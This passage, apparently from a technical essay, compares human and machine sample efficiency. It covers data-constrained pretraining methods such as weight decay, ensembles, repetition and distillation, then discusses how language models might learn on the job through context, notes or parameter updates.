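| Original | 0.34 | 0.28 | 4.5 times | 8.5 times |
| Corrected | 0.35 | 0.37 | 4.1 times | 7 times |

The middle column is based on the size of the brain. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel puts frontier models at roughly 5 trillion parameters and the brain at 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. (Another common estimate is 150 trillion, which would raise the 4.5 to 4.9.) If each synapse counts as one parameter, the brain is 20 times larger. The Chinchilla law predicts that networks of that size would still need far more data than people do. Patel rounds the limit for unlimited parameters to 10, compares it with a human advantage of thousands to millions, and concludes that people are on "a different scaling curve altogether".

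His calculation assumes that the developer split the compute in the best way, but developers often train small models on far more text than is optimal under the law, because small models are cheaper to run. Suppose an ordinary network had 49 billion parameters, the number that DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses for each token, and trained on the same 33 trillion tokens. By the same formula, unlimited parameters would cut the data it needs by a factor of 23 with the original constants and 77 with the corrected ones. Both factors are much larger than 8.5 but still tiny compared with a gap of a hundred thousand.

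### Why the law might not settle it

Lovelace and colleagues point out that the Chinchilla law assumes every training token is new. Under that assumption, a developer can improve a model only by making it larger or finding more text. The law doesn't cover a learner that trains on the same text many times or does far more computation on each sentence. Its limit for unlimited parameters therefore applies only to one way of training, not to neural networks in general.

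The Chinchilla law adds the parameter term and the data term separately, so it implies that extra text helps a small model exactly as much as a large one. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters repeatedly on 100 to 400 million tokens. Extra parameters helped less when text was scarce, as it is for the brain. On this evidence, the law overstates how much size alone can help, so it can't be relied on to support the argument from brain size, and any large saving in text has to come from training differently.

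### Two hundred million tokens and unlimited compute

Kim and colleagues looked for that saving by training on a fixed 200 million tokens of web pages, a little less than a person encounters in 18 years, with no limit on compute.

Kim and colleagues began with the usual methods. A network with 300 million parameters improved over the first several epochs, then started to overfit, and its loss on new text rose. Larger networks had the same problem. Even when the researchers chose the best number of epochs for each size, a network with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

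The first remedy was weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. A parameter then stays large only if the data keeps pushing it up, which makes it harder for the network to store accidents of particular sentences. Developers usually set weight decay to 0.1. For the two largest networks, the best value was 3.2, more than 30 times as much. With that change, larger networks did better again, and the loss followed the curve

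$$L = \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}} + 3.43$$

with $N$ in billions. The second term is what remains however large the network gets.

The other remedy was an ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions are averaged. The networks start from different random parameters and train separately on the same text in different orders. Three networks of 300 million parameters did better than the curve predicts for a single network of any size. Kim and colleagues cite a theory that text often contains several clues to what comes next, and that a single network tends to learn only one of them, while different networks learn different ones. The theory fits their finding that each member of a large ensemble should overfit more than a single network should, with twice the epochs and half the weight decay.

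To turn a lower loss into a saving of data, they asked how many tokens the standard method would need to match it.

| Method | Lowest loss, extrapolated | Data saved, extrapolated | Data saved by the best models they trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with the best size and number of epochs | 3.75 | – | – |
| Heavy weight decay, unlimited parameters | 3.43 | 2.29 times | 2.09 times |
| The same, with unlimited ensemble members | 3.17 | 5.17 times | 3.75 times |

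The standard method's loss of 3.75 is measured, since its loss stops falling. The drop in loss from 3.75 to 3.17 means the model typically gives the correct next token about 1.8 times the probability. The headline figure of 5.17 is for infinitely many infinitely large networks, so the figure of 3.75 from five networks of 1.4 billion parameters each is the firmer result.

Kim and colleagues then repeated the work with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens, and fitted a curve of the form $E + A/D^{\alpha}$ to each method's best losses. The exponents all came out between 0.23 and 0.24, and the values of $E$ between 1.89 and 1.96. If two methods really share $E$ and $\alpha$ and differ only in $A$, the better one saves the same fraction of the data at every scale:

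$$\frac{D_{\text{standard}}}{D_{\text{better}}} = \left(\frac{A_{\text{standard}}}{A_{\text{better}}}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

So the saving would stay the same as the corpus grew. This is uncertain, because the fit estimates three constants from only four corpus sizes, and some of the points are themselves extrapolations. However, *Neural Scaling Laws for Boosted Jet Tagging* (2026) reports a similar pattern in particle physics, where training repeatedly on the same collision data left the exponent for data almost unchanged and mainly changed the constant in front.

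### NanoGPT Slowrun

In February 2026, the research group Q Labs started *NanoGPT Slowrun*, a public contest on the same problem. Entrants get 100 million tokens of web text, and the lowest loss on new text wins. Some tracks limit training to between 15 minutes and two hours on one eight-processor machine, while the main track has almost no limit.

The organizers first announced a 2.4-fold saving of data and soon afterwards a 5.5-fold one. On 19 March, Q Labs claimed a tenfold saving, because an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total had matched what a standard model learns from a billion tokens. The best entry in the contest's own table, from 23 April, has a loss of 3.001 and took 68 hours on 32 processors. In June, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, reported a loss of 2.987 and a saving of 12.9 times. Their method works as follows:

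1. Start five networks of 1.8 billion parameters from different random values.
2. Train each in cycles of two epochs. A cycle starts with large changes to the parameters, which push the network towards a new solution, and ends with small ones, which let it settle. Save a copy after every cycle.
3. After the first eight cycles, train each new copy to imitate the previous copy's predictions as well as to predict the text.
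4. Use a small sample of text that no copy has seen to decide how much weight each copy's predictions should get, then average them.

With 96 cycles for each network, training produces 480 copies after a total of 960 epochs. Each copy takes little compute to train, and averaging their predictions works because the copies make different mistakes. When Mandal and colleagues picked the best combination of eight copies from a shorter run, most of the eight were individually worse than copies they left out.

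The savings depend heavily on the baseline. Q Labs measures them against nanochat, a simple open training program that goes through its text once. The first contest entry's loss of 3.402 already counts as a 3.9-fold saving on the curve in the June paper, so the 2.4 figure must come from a different baseline. On the same curve, eight ordinary networks trained for 32 epochs each score about 10 without any of the new techniques. Kim and colleagues measured against a method that already reread its text the best number of times, so their 5.17-fold saving is harder to achieve than the same saving over nanochat, and the 12.9 figure should not be read as more than twice the achievement.

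The curve is also nearly flat in this region, so a small change in loss translates into a large difference in data. The step from 12 to 12.9 corresponds to a fall in loss of only 0.016. Results on tests of knowledge and reasoning are even noisier. The longest run saved 16 times the data as measured by its average score on three such tests, but on one of them, a test of everyday physical reasoning, it scored slightly lower than a run with about a quarter as many epochs.

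### When rereading stops helping

Slowrun's networks go over their text almost two hundred times each, while the standard advice has been to stop after about four. That advice comes from a 2023 paper by Muennighoff and colleagues, which found four epochs nearly as good as the same amount of fresh text. They modelled repetition by giving each further epoch less value than the one before. If $U$ is the number of distinct tokens and $R$ the number of *extra* epochs, the text is worth

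$$U\left(1 + R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)\right)$$

fresh tokens, where the constant $R^{*}$ sets how fast the value runs out. On this formula repetition becomes useless in the end but never does any harm.

Lovelace and colleagues found that it does do harm, and that each extra epoch does more than the last. Their simplest law keeps the Chinchilla terms, counts repeated tokens as if they were fresh, and adds a penalty for overfitting:

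$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{\left(U(1+R)\right)^{\beta}} + P\,R\,\frac{N}{U}$$

The penalty grows with the number of extra epochs and with the size of the network relative to the amount of text. Under the fuller version of the law, a developer with a lot of compute and little text should train a larger network for fewer epochs, the opposite of what Muennighoff and colleagues advised. Lovelace and colleagues tested this by training the network that was optimal under each law for a single compute budget and 500 million tokens. The 2023 law gave 950 million parameters and 7 epochs, while theirs gave 2.2 billion parameters and 3 epochs and produced the better network. They trace the disagreement to the constants in the 2023 paper, which came from Hoffmann and colleagues' runs and fitted the new runs badly even when no text was repeated.

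Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, attribute several other disagreements to differences in what each experiment held fixed. They trained networks of eight sizes on the same billion tokens. The best number of epochs fell from about 15 for the network with 127 million parameters to about 4 for the one with 2 billion. When they gave larger networks proportionally more text, the best number hardly changed. So researchers who said that large models can't tolerate repetition and those who found no such trend could both be right.

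They also worked out when repeated tokens are worth, on average, half as much as fresh ones. For a network that trains on $D$ tokens in all, including repeats, this happens at about

$$2.7\left(\frac{D}{N}\right)^{0.24}$$

epochs, which is five or six at 20 tokens per parameter and about ten at 300. The spacing of the repeats matters as well. Going over one part of the text many times in a row before moving on was far worse than returning to it once per epoch. Computer code wore out faster than books, probably because code is more predictable.

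The number of useful epochs still varies widely between studies:

| Study | How it trained | Epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Chai and Xiong | one network, no weight decay, 1 billion tokens | best at 15 (127 million parameters) to 4 (2 billion) |
| Kim and colleagues | one network, tuned weight decay, 200 million tokens | best at 16 (up to 300 million parameters) or 8 (larger) |
| Mandal and colleagues | five networks, 480 saved copies, 100 million tokens | 192 for each network, 960 in total |

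Most of this variation seems to come from how well each method prevents overfitting. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut their penalty by about 70%. Mandal and colleagues don't claim that a single network keeps improving for 192 epochs, but later copies of the network in their method remain useful because they differ from the earlier ones. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) found that single networks did best at roughly 9 to 14 epochs, and that an ensemble of four clearly outperformed one wider network that used the same compute.

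Weight decay also explains much of the apparent advantage of diffusion models like the one among the 2025 BabyLM winners. On a small corpus with the usual weight decay, Xu and colleagues' diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and their ordinary model 3.88. With much more weight decay, the losses were 3.48 and 3.42. Hiding part of the text, as diffusion models do, still helped ordinary models. When Xu and colleagues also trained them to predict the next token from partly masked text, the improvement was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much data.

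### Making new text from old text

Another way to use compute is to have a model write more training text. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight networks generate text without a prompt, then trained one new network on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens. This is a form of distillation, in which one model learns from another's output. The new network kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage and needed an eighth of the compute to run.

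More surprisingly, a network that learned partly from the output of a single network its own size did better than its teacher. The teacher had learned only from the original text, so it can't have passed on any new facts. Kim and colleagues cite a theory that the student in effect combines two networks, the teacher and itself, and so gets some of the benefit of an ensemble. Mandal and colleagues give another reason for their own version, in which the student is trained on the teacher's full probabilities. The original text shows only which word came next, while the probabilities also show which other words would have been reasonable.

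Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining starts by finding pairs of documents in the corpus on related subjects, such as two articles about the same illness. It trains a model to write the second document when given the first. The model then writes new documents based on existing ones, and the final network trains on the old and new text together. This should help because ordinary pretraining handles documents one at a time and has no direct way to learn how one relates to another. A person who reads two accounts of an event compares them, and this method gives the network practice at something similar. As with self-distillation, the new text can bring out connections that the corpus already contains, but any facts the model invents may be wrong.

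In a stranger approach, researchers train a network on data that isn't language before training it on text, hoping that it will then need less text. The data comes from cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change step by step. One simple rule determines each cell's next state from its current state and those of its neighbours. A program can generate any number of these grids, each with a different rule. To predict a grid's next state, the network has to infer the rule from the previous states, which is practice at in-context learning.

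The grids contain no words or facts, so anything a network learns from them must be a general way of processing sequences. In Chollet's terms, this is a better prior for learning, close to what Patel thinks evolution supplied. But the benefit probably depends on how closely the artificial sequences resemble language. Yang and colleagues trained a network on nested brackets first, and this didn't consistently help it with the hard parts of English grammar, even though brackets resemble grammar more than coloured cells do.

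### Compared with the human gap

A 12.9-fold saving would reduce a gap of 100,000 to about 7,800, and a gap of 1,000, the lowest of the earlier estimates, to 78. The savings from different methods can't simply be multiplied, because most of them overlap. Slowrun's networks are already very large for their text, so they already have much of the benefit in the infinite-parameter calculation, and they also use heavy weight decay, ensembles and distillation. A frontier developer would gain less than the full 12.9-fold saving, because developers already repeat their best text.

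Under the formula for constant savings, with an exponent of 0.235, Kim and colleagues' 5.17-fold saving corresponds to cutting the constant $A$ to about two-thirds of its original value. A 100,000-fold saving would mean cutting it to a fifteenth.

These ratios depend on how much text a frontier model needs. Slowrun allows a more direct comparison, because its 100 million tokens are about 75 million words, which is within the range that a child has heard by the age of 12. After all 960 epochs, the ensemble correctly answered 49% of a set of easy school science questions, most of which offer four choices. Most people would find this model ignorant, even though it was produced by the best method found so far for learning from a child's quantity of language. The comparison isn't exact, because the child learned from conversation, sight and lessons, while the networks learned from random web pages.

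Savings could be larger when a pretrained model has to learn one more subject. Kim and colleagues continued training a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on mathematical text. Eight copies trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens scored 40.6%, averaged over three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for ordinary training on 73 billion. They call this a 17.5-fold saving. Some of it reflects better settings, though. Changing the batch size, which is how much text the network processes before each adjustment, raised the score from 30.6% to 34.5% on the same 4 billion tokens, and they didn't retune the run on 73 billion. Even so, the methods may be most practical here, because specialized text is scarce and going over a small corpus many times takes little compute.

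The compute required becomes a serious obstacle with a whole pretraining corpus. Slowrun's networks have 18 parameters for every token of text. At that ratio, each network for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens would need about 600 trillion parameters, several times the number of synapses in a human brain. No developer can test whether the full saving holds at that size. The largest corpus in Kim and colleagues' main experiments was 1.6 billion tokens, so applying their constant saving to a frontier model means extrapolating to a corpus about 20,000 times larger.

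Nearly all of these experiments measure loss, or scores on easy tests that suit small models. The BabyLM models at this scale lacked some abilities, such as reliable in-context learning, and a method that lowers the loss on a small corpus might not help models learn them from less text.

One form of the brain-size argument remains possible, because nobody has trained a network with as many parameters per token as the brain has synapses. By 18, a person has about 350,000 synapses for every token of language she has heard or read, while Slowrun has 18 parameters per token. Kim and colleagues' curve suggests that this difference hardly matters, since it predicts that going from 1.4 billion parameters to 100 trillion would lower the loss by only about 0.035. But that prediction extends a curve through four points by a factor of 70,000, and it assumes that the larger network would learn in the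 same way as the small ones.

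## Learning a job while doing it

Training on a fixed body of text can only teach what somebody has written down. Much of what an employee needs to know isn't in any document, and she learns it from colleagues after she starts.

Suppose a new analyst at a haulage firm writes a weekly summary of late deliveries. After the first one, her manager tells her to compare the figures with the same week last year, not the week before. The next week he asks her to take out a client's name. In the third summary he moves the plan for fixing a delay above the explanation of what caused it. By the fifth week she rarely needs correcting, and she has worked out for herself that she should also leave out what a supplier charged, because other branches read the summary.

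A language model doing the same job can keep the manager's corrections in its context (its current input), in notes it looks up later, or in its parameters.

### Corrections in the context

The easiest method is to leave the corrections in the input. They then affect everything the model writes through a calculation called attention. For each token, every attention layer of a transformer stores two lists of numbers, a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. To process a new token, the layer computes a third list, the query $q$, compares it with the stored keys, and mixes the values according to how well their keys match:

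$$\text{output} = \sum_j w_j v_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{\exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_i \exp(q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the lists. When the model is about to compare this week's figure with another, the query can match the keys for "same week last year", and the matching values make the right comparison more likely. One mention can be enough, because the model learned in pretraining how to compute useful keys and values.

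The stored lists take up a lot of memory. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel calculates that Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model from Meta, stores 320 kilobytes for each token in its context. Its parameters hold only 0.075 bits for each token it was trained on, about 35 million times less. At 2,000 words an hour, six months of full-time work comes to about 2.8 million tokens. Keeping them in context would take nearly 900 gigabytes, over six times as much as the model's parameters. Newer designs need less memory per token, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro accepts a million tokens, so keeping six months of words in context is nearly feasible. But Patel puts an hour of video at about a million tokens, so a model that also had to watch the analyst's screen would fill its context during the first morning.

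Models also don't use everything in their context. For *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write 500 sets of unfamiliar material, such as the laws of an invented country or the manual for a fictional drone fleet, with 1,899 tasks that depend on it. GPT-5.1, the best of ten models from late 2025, solved 23.7% of the tasks. A model that didn't get the material solved less than 1%, so prior knowledge alone was almost no help.

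The 23.7% score understates how much the models got right, because a task counts as solved only if the answer meets every criterion, and tasks have 16.6 criteria on average. If the criteria were independent, a model that met each one 92% of the time would solve about the same share of tasks. Still, over half of GPT-5.1's failed answers ignored something in the material, and over 60% misapplied something. All the models did worse with longer inputs.

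Most of these tasks also differ from the analyst's because their requirements are largely written down. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced about 17,500 of the test's requirements to their origin in the material. The material stated 72% of them outright, and less than 3% rested only on an example, a convention or a repeated pattern, as the analyst's unwritten rules do. Models solved an average of only 11.8% of the tasks that required them to infer a law from data or work out how a simulated world behaves. Epoch AI's *CL-bench Life* describes a companion test closer to her situation, because it uses everyday messages and fragmented notes.

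Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly during 2026, so today's models may do much better on CL-bench. But *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* reports that twelve methods for getting more out of the context gave only limited gains over giving the model all the material.

### Corrections in written notes

At the end of a session, a model can also write down what it learned. Before the next session, software searches the notes and puts the relevant ones into the context. A typical search converts the current task and every note into lists of numbers and picks the notes whose lists are closest to the task's. This can easily miss a relevant note. For example, a search prompted by a paragraph about a supplier's price might not find the note "no client names in the summary", although the reason for that note also applies to the price.

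Notes are very effective when the search finds the right ones. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) asked a model with 7 billion parameters about natural disasters that happened after its training. The model got nothing right without help, but 91% of its answers were correct in every detail when a search always supplied the right article.

The content of the notes matters too. Li and colleagues compared several ways of keeping experience from one attempt to the next in their text games, which have strange hidden rules. The table gives average best scores.

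| What the model keeps | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.7 | 53.4 |
| Complete records of earlier attempts | 63.3 | 60.9 |
| Short lessons written after each attempt | 61.6 | 64.8 |
| Procedures taken from successful attempts only | 56.1 | 50.7 |
| Instructions and a helper program, revised after each attempt | 62.4 | 66.1 |

Complete records worked best for Kimi K3, while Opus 5 did better with lessons or revised instructions. A summary can turn one bad result into a false rule. In a game about combining ingredients to make gems, a single combination failed, and the revised instructions for Opus 5 then ruled out many others, including one that would have worked. The complete record would have shown how little evidence supported the rule.

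Both models did better still in OpenCode, general-purpose software in which the model controls when it looks back at earlier feedback or runs a calculation. Opus 5 scored 74.5 in OpenCode and 81.8 in Claude Code, which is made by Opus 5's developer. The best human players scored 84.3. Better ways of handling experience can therefore close much of the gap without changing the model's parameters.

Half of the games can also change their characters or layout between attempts while keeping the same underlying rule, much as the analyst might get a new manager. In an office game, Opus 5 applied a rule it had learned from earlier bosses to new ones, while the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 tested each new boss's preferences from scratch. Changing the surroundings cut Sonnet 5's rate of improvement by more than half and Opus 5's by about a seventh.

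Agents score lower on tests built from realistic office work. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) contains 120 tasks from 89 professional roles, and each task has five linked assignments. An agent must pass each assignment to unlock the next. It can keep notes and skills throughout, but its parameters stay fixed. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished all five in 23.3% of tasks.

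These scores don't reveal how much the agent learned. Assignments that an agent never reaches count as failures. If it passes each assignment it attempts with probability $p$, the share it clears is

$$\frac{p+p^2+p^3+p^4+p^5}{5}$$

With $p = 0.76$, an agent that learned nothing would clear about 47% of assignments and finish about 25% of tasks, close to the real results. The results could equally come from an agent that learned a lot while the assignments got harder. To tell these apart, researchers have to give the same agent the same tasks with and without its earlier experience, as *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) does with five streams of 100 tasks.

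Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* also reports each system's gain from experience, over 301 tasks in six sequences. The sequences cover areas including software engineering, database queries and demand forecasting, according to *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026). Systems using plain in-context learning took the top two places on the leaderboard. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 0.241 both with plain in-context learning and in Claude Code, which cost more to run. More elaborate handling of experience doesn't always help, as was also the case in Li and colleagues' games.

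### Why training on a correction may not be enough

Changing a model's parameters would make a correction permanent without using up context. But models often learn something narrower from fine-tuning than from reading the same material in context.

The best-known example is the reversal curse. Someone who learns that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time* can also say who directed *A Journey Through Time*. In one experiment in *The Reversal Curse* (2023), a small GPT-3 model was fine-tuned on invented facts like this. It gave the right name 99.9% of the time when the question followed the order of the training sentence, but never when the order was reversed. When the facts were in the prompt instead, models of most sizes answered every reversed question correctly.

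*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry et al., 2025) tested this more widely by giving Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same material either in context or through fine-tuning. Some of the material was nonsense comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and some described 110 kinds of animals and objects, with an invented word replacing every noun, verb and adjective. In-context learning generally did better on reversals and on conclusions that required combining two facts. The advantage was smaller when the facts belonged to a larger body of connected knowledge, and it nearly disappeared for categories about which the material gave only one fact.

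The researchers had a model read the material in context and write out rephrasings, reversals and other conclusions, then added these to the fine-tuning data. This closed much of the gap between fine-tuning and in-context learning, and in many cases fine-tuning then did better. For the haulage firm, this would mean having the model work out what follows from "take the client's name out" before training on it.

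Other remedies may produce less generalization than they appear to. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) studied training methods that help models reverse facts by hiding words and having the model restore them. The models seemed to store the two directions of a fact as separate entries, and reversal worked only if training had required the model to predict the missing name.

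### People and models on the same new facts

Han and McClelland (2025), in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don’t*, taught people and language models the same invented ranking of five famous Americans by chess ability, with Lincoln above Einstein and Einstein above Kennedy, for example. Learners judged whether statements about neighbours in the ranking were true or false, always with the two names in the same order, and then found out whether they were right. The test reversed the order of the names and included people further apart in the ranking.

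| Learner | Repetitions to pass 90% on the training statements | Test accuracy, ranking fits expectations | Test accuracy, ranking goes against them |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 90% | 86% |
| Fine-tuned models | 35 | 79% | 73% |
| Models learning in context | 2 | below people | below people |

(In the third column, Einstein ranks above Elvis Presley. In the fourth, Presley ranks above Einstein.)

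The fine-tuned models needed only 3.5 times as many repetitions as people, far less than the ratios for learning from scratch, though this number depends on the training settings. The models differed more from people in what they learned. They remembered the original statements perfectly but did no better than chance when the names changed places.

Of the 54 people in the analysis, 37 said they had the whole ranking in mind during the test, not just memorized pairs, although nobody had told them to build a ranking. They were more accurate and faster than the others. When Han and McClelland gave Llama 3.1 70B the ranking as a single line in its context, it answered almost perfectly.

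The test scores slightly overstate how well people learn, because they exclude the quarter of participants who hadn't learned the original statements well enough. The models also date from 2023 and 2024. A current reasoning model might well write out the ranking, as GPT-6 Astra did when it invented a notation for each ARC game. That would improve learning in context, but not learning from ordinary fine-tuning.

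### Catastrophic forgetting

Fine-tuning can also damage what a model already knows. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and McCloskey and Cohen described it in small networks in 1989. The cause is that many skills share the same parameters. The gradient $\nabla L$ is the list of directions in which changing the parameters would raise a loss fastest. Training takes a small step of size $\eta$ against the gradient of the new material's loss, and the loss on old material changes by about

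$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\, \nabla L_{\text{old}}\cdot \nabla L_{\text{new}}$$

If the two gradients conflict, the product is negative and the old loss rises. In pretraining, old and new subjects are mixed together, so the model's parameters have to suit both. When it later trains only on late deliveries, there are no gradients from the old subjects to counteract changes that raise their loss.

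A common remedy for forgetting is to mix old examples into the new training. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) object in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* that a model then has to be retrained on more and more old examples as it gains experience. Another remedy is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares the added parameters to sticky notes in a cookbook, which can change a recipe but can't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

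People forget too, but usually more gradually. Transformer explains that the hippocampus stores new memories quickly in largely separate groups of cells, while the neocortex changes slowly. Once its context ends, a standard language model has no equivalent of the hippocampus.

### How developers add a skill now

Developers mostly add skills before release, by fine-tuning on expert demonstrations and by reinforcement learning. Lampinen and colleagues note that fine-tuning often takes hundreds to thousands of examples to generalize well.

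A common form of reinforcement learning, group relative policy optimization, scores a group of attempts at the same task and compares each score $r_i$ with the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training makes an attempt more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. If 4 of 16 attempts pass, $A_i$ is about +1.7 for each pass and −0.6 for each failure. If all 16 fail, the model learns nothing, because no attempt did better than another. In the basic version, every token of an attempt gets the same credit, so it takes many attempts to find out which choices mattered.

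If a quarter of attempts pass, a pass-or-fail mark carries at most 0.8 bits of information. The manager's correction about last year's figures carries around 50 bits, at the earlier estimate of 4 bits a token, and specifies exactly what to change. So part of the analyst's advantage is that she gets better feedback and can use it.

This kind of training also needs tasks that a developer can repeat. Patel argues that checkable answers aren't enough. A thousand agents can work on identical copies of a software project, but Amazon would block a thousand agents practising at its checkout. He thinks this helps to explain why models have improved more slowly at using ordinary websites than at coding. Developers can build copies of popular websites, but nobody can rerun an election or a court case a thousand times. The haulage firm's manager can't mark a thousand versions of one week's summary either.

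Writing repeatable office tasks takes a lot of expert work. More than 50 experts wrote the 120 tasks in *Continual Learning Exam* and over 16,000 marking criteria, about 27 for each assignment. *Continual Learning Exam* suggests that others could also use the benchmark for training. The analyst needed one manager and three corrections, although she brought years of schooling and office experience.

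### Updating the parameters during use

The ARC solvers described earlier use test-time training to adjust their parameters for each puzzle, then discard the changes. To learn a job, a model would have to keep these changes.

Google has tried designing networks that keep learning while in use. Its Titans design adds a small memory module that changes its own parameters in response to surprising input, while the main model stays frozen. Google's later Nested Learning design has layers that change at different speeds, so that fast ones can absorb new information while slow ones preserve old knowledge. According to the publication Transformer, a Nested Learning model called HOPE beat standard transformers on several tests, but it had at most 1.3 billion parameters and the tests didn't measure whether it could learn new skills in real settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning,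 told Transformer that the method is "probably just making the model forget a little bit less".

Sparse memory fine-tuning, which Lin and colleagues developed at Meta, tries to avoid forgetting by changing only parameters that old knowledge rarely uses:

1. Replace one layer of the network with a memory of a million slots. Each slot has a key and a value, as in attention, but here both are parameters, and each token uses only a few slots.
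2. Record which slots the model uses when it reads ordinary pretraining text.
3. When new material arrives, count which slots it uses.
4. Give a high score to slots that the new material uses heavily and ordinary text seldom uses.
5. Train only the few hundred slots with the highest scores and freeze everything else.

In the earlier formula, the old loss hardly depends on these slots, so changing them hardly affects it. Lin and colleagues taught 1,000 facts, one after another, to a model with 1.3 billion parameters, then tested it on older general knowledge. Its score fell by 11%, compared with 71% for LoRA and 89% for ordinary fine-tuning, although it had learned the new facts at least as well. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such memory layers to already pretrained models and also reports fast learning with little forgetting.

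This result is about forgetting more than sample efficiency. Lin and colleagues taught each fact by filling a batch of 64 examples with paraphrases of it. They also tested only factual questions, and a rule about what to leave out of a summary is harder to store as a fact.

On-policy self-distillation seems closer to what the analyst does, because it tries to make permanent what a model has already understood in context. "On-policy" means that the model trains on its own attempts. Shenfeld and colleagues' version works as follows:

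1. Give one copy of the model, the student, a task $x$ and have it write an answer $y$.
2. Give another copy, the teacher, the same task along with an expert's example $c$.
3. At every token of the student's answer, compare the probabilities that the two copies assign to possible next tokens.
4. Change the student's parameters so that its probabilities move towards the teacher's.

The basic loss is

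$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x,c)}\right]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ gives the student's probabilities and $\pi$ the teacher's. It is zero when the student answers just as it would with the example in front of it. For the haulage firm, $c$ could be the manager's corrections. The model would practise writing summaries without seeing them until it wrote as if it had.

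The student gets feedback on every token rather than one mark for the whole answer. It also changes less than if it had to copy the expert word for word, which seems to protect its other abilities. The table shows how well the 7-billion-parameter model learned the news about disasters. One of the indirect questions is which countries needed international aid that year.

| Method | Every detail right | Indirect questions right |
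|---|---|---|
| Training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Right article supplied in context | 91% | 100% |

Self-distillation therefore kept nearly all the benefit of having the article in context. In another experiment, a model learned three skills in a row (answering science questions, using software tools, and clinical reasoning) without losing the earlier ones. With ordinary fine-tuning, each skill declined once training on the next one began.

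The method takes about 2.5 times as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning. It did worse than fine-tuning on a model with 3 billion parameters, which was too weak at in-context learning to be a good teacher. It beat fine-tuning by 4 points at 7 billion parameters and by 7 points at 14 billion. Student models sometimes began answers with "Based on the text..." when there was no text. The disaster articles contained about 200,000 tokens, and the questions and answers made from them contained about five times as many, so the model still needed far more practice than someone who reads the news once. The model also learned only three skills in a row, a short sequence compared with months of small corrections.

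Other researchers have used the same idea with different kinds of feedback. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) describes a version in which the teacher sees error messages. A model gets many of these as it works, and no expert has to provide them.

### Are longer contexts and better notes enough?

Patel has argued since June 2025 that the lack of continual learning is a major obstacle to general AI. He thinks no shared training run can cover the details specific to each job, company and problem. He compares learning from notes to teaching the saxophone by having each student try it once, write down what went wrong and hand the notes to the next student, who has never played. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed that the lack of continual learning is a major problem.

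Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, holds a similar but more radical view. In a September 2025 interview with Patel, he argued that language models can't learn on the job, however large they get, and that a system able to do so wouldn't need a separate training phase.

Others expect existing methods to be enough. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI wrote that scaling up current systems would produce something indistinguishable from human continual learning. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that the problem may be easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the weaker claim that models could transform the world even without continual learning.

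For the analyst's summary, the evidence favours the optimists. Her few rules can be written down on a page. Models in Han and McClelland's experiment learned from context in fewer repetitions than people did, and Li and colleagues' results show that a good system of notes can carry rules from one attempt to the next. The people who reorganized what they had learned did better, but they had built a one-line ranking, which could easily be written in a note.

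Patel's argument is stronger for skills that nobody can put into words, such as judging which delays will upset a client. The analyst may learn this from hundreds of small reactions, none of which would make a useful note. Keeping all the reactions in context would preserve the evidence, but models get worse at using their context as it gets longer. Patel quotes Amodei as saying that this can happen when developers train a model on short contexts and then run it on long ones. Training on longer contexts might help, but the training would also need tasks that last for weeks.

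Deployed systems learn on the job mostly through context and notes. *Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, describes Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex as having built-in procedures for keeping memories and skills, within which the agent can choose what to keep. Google lets business customers adapt Gemini with LoRA, but the customer has to prepare the examples and start the training.

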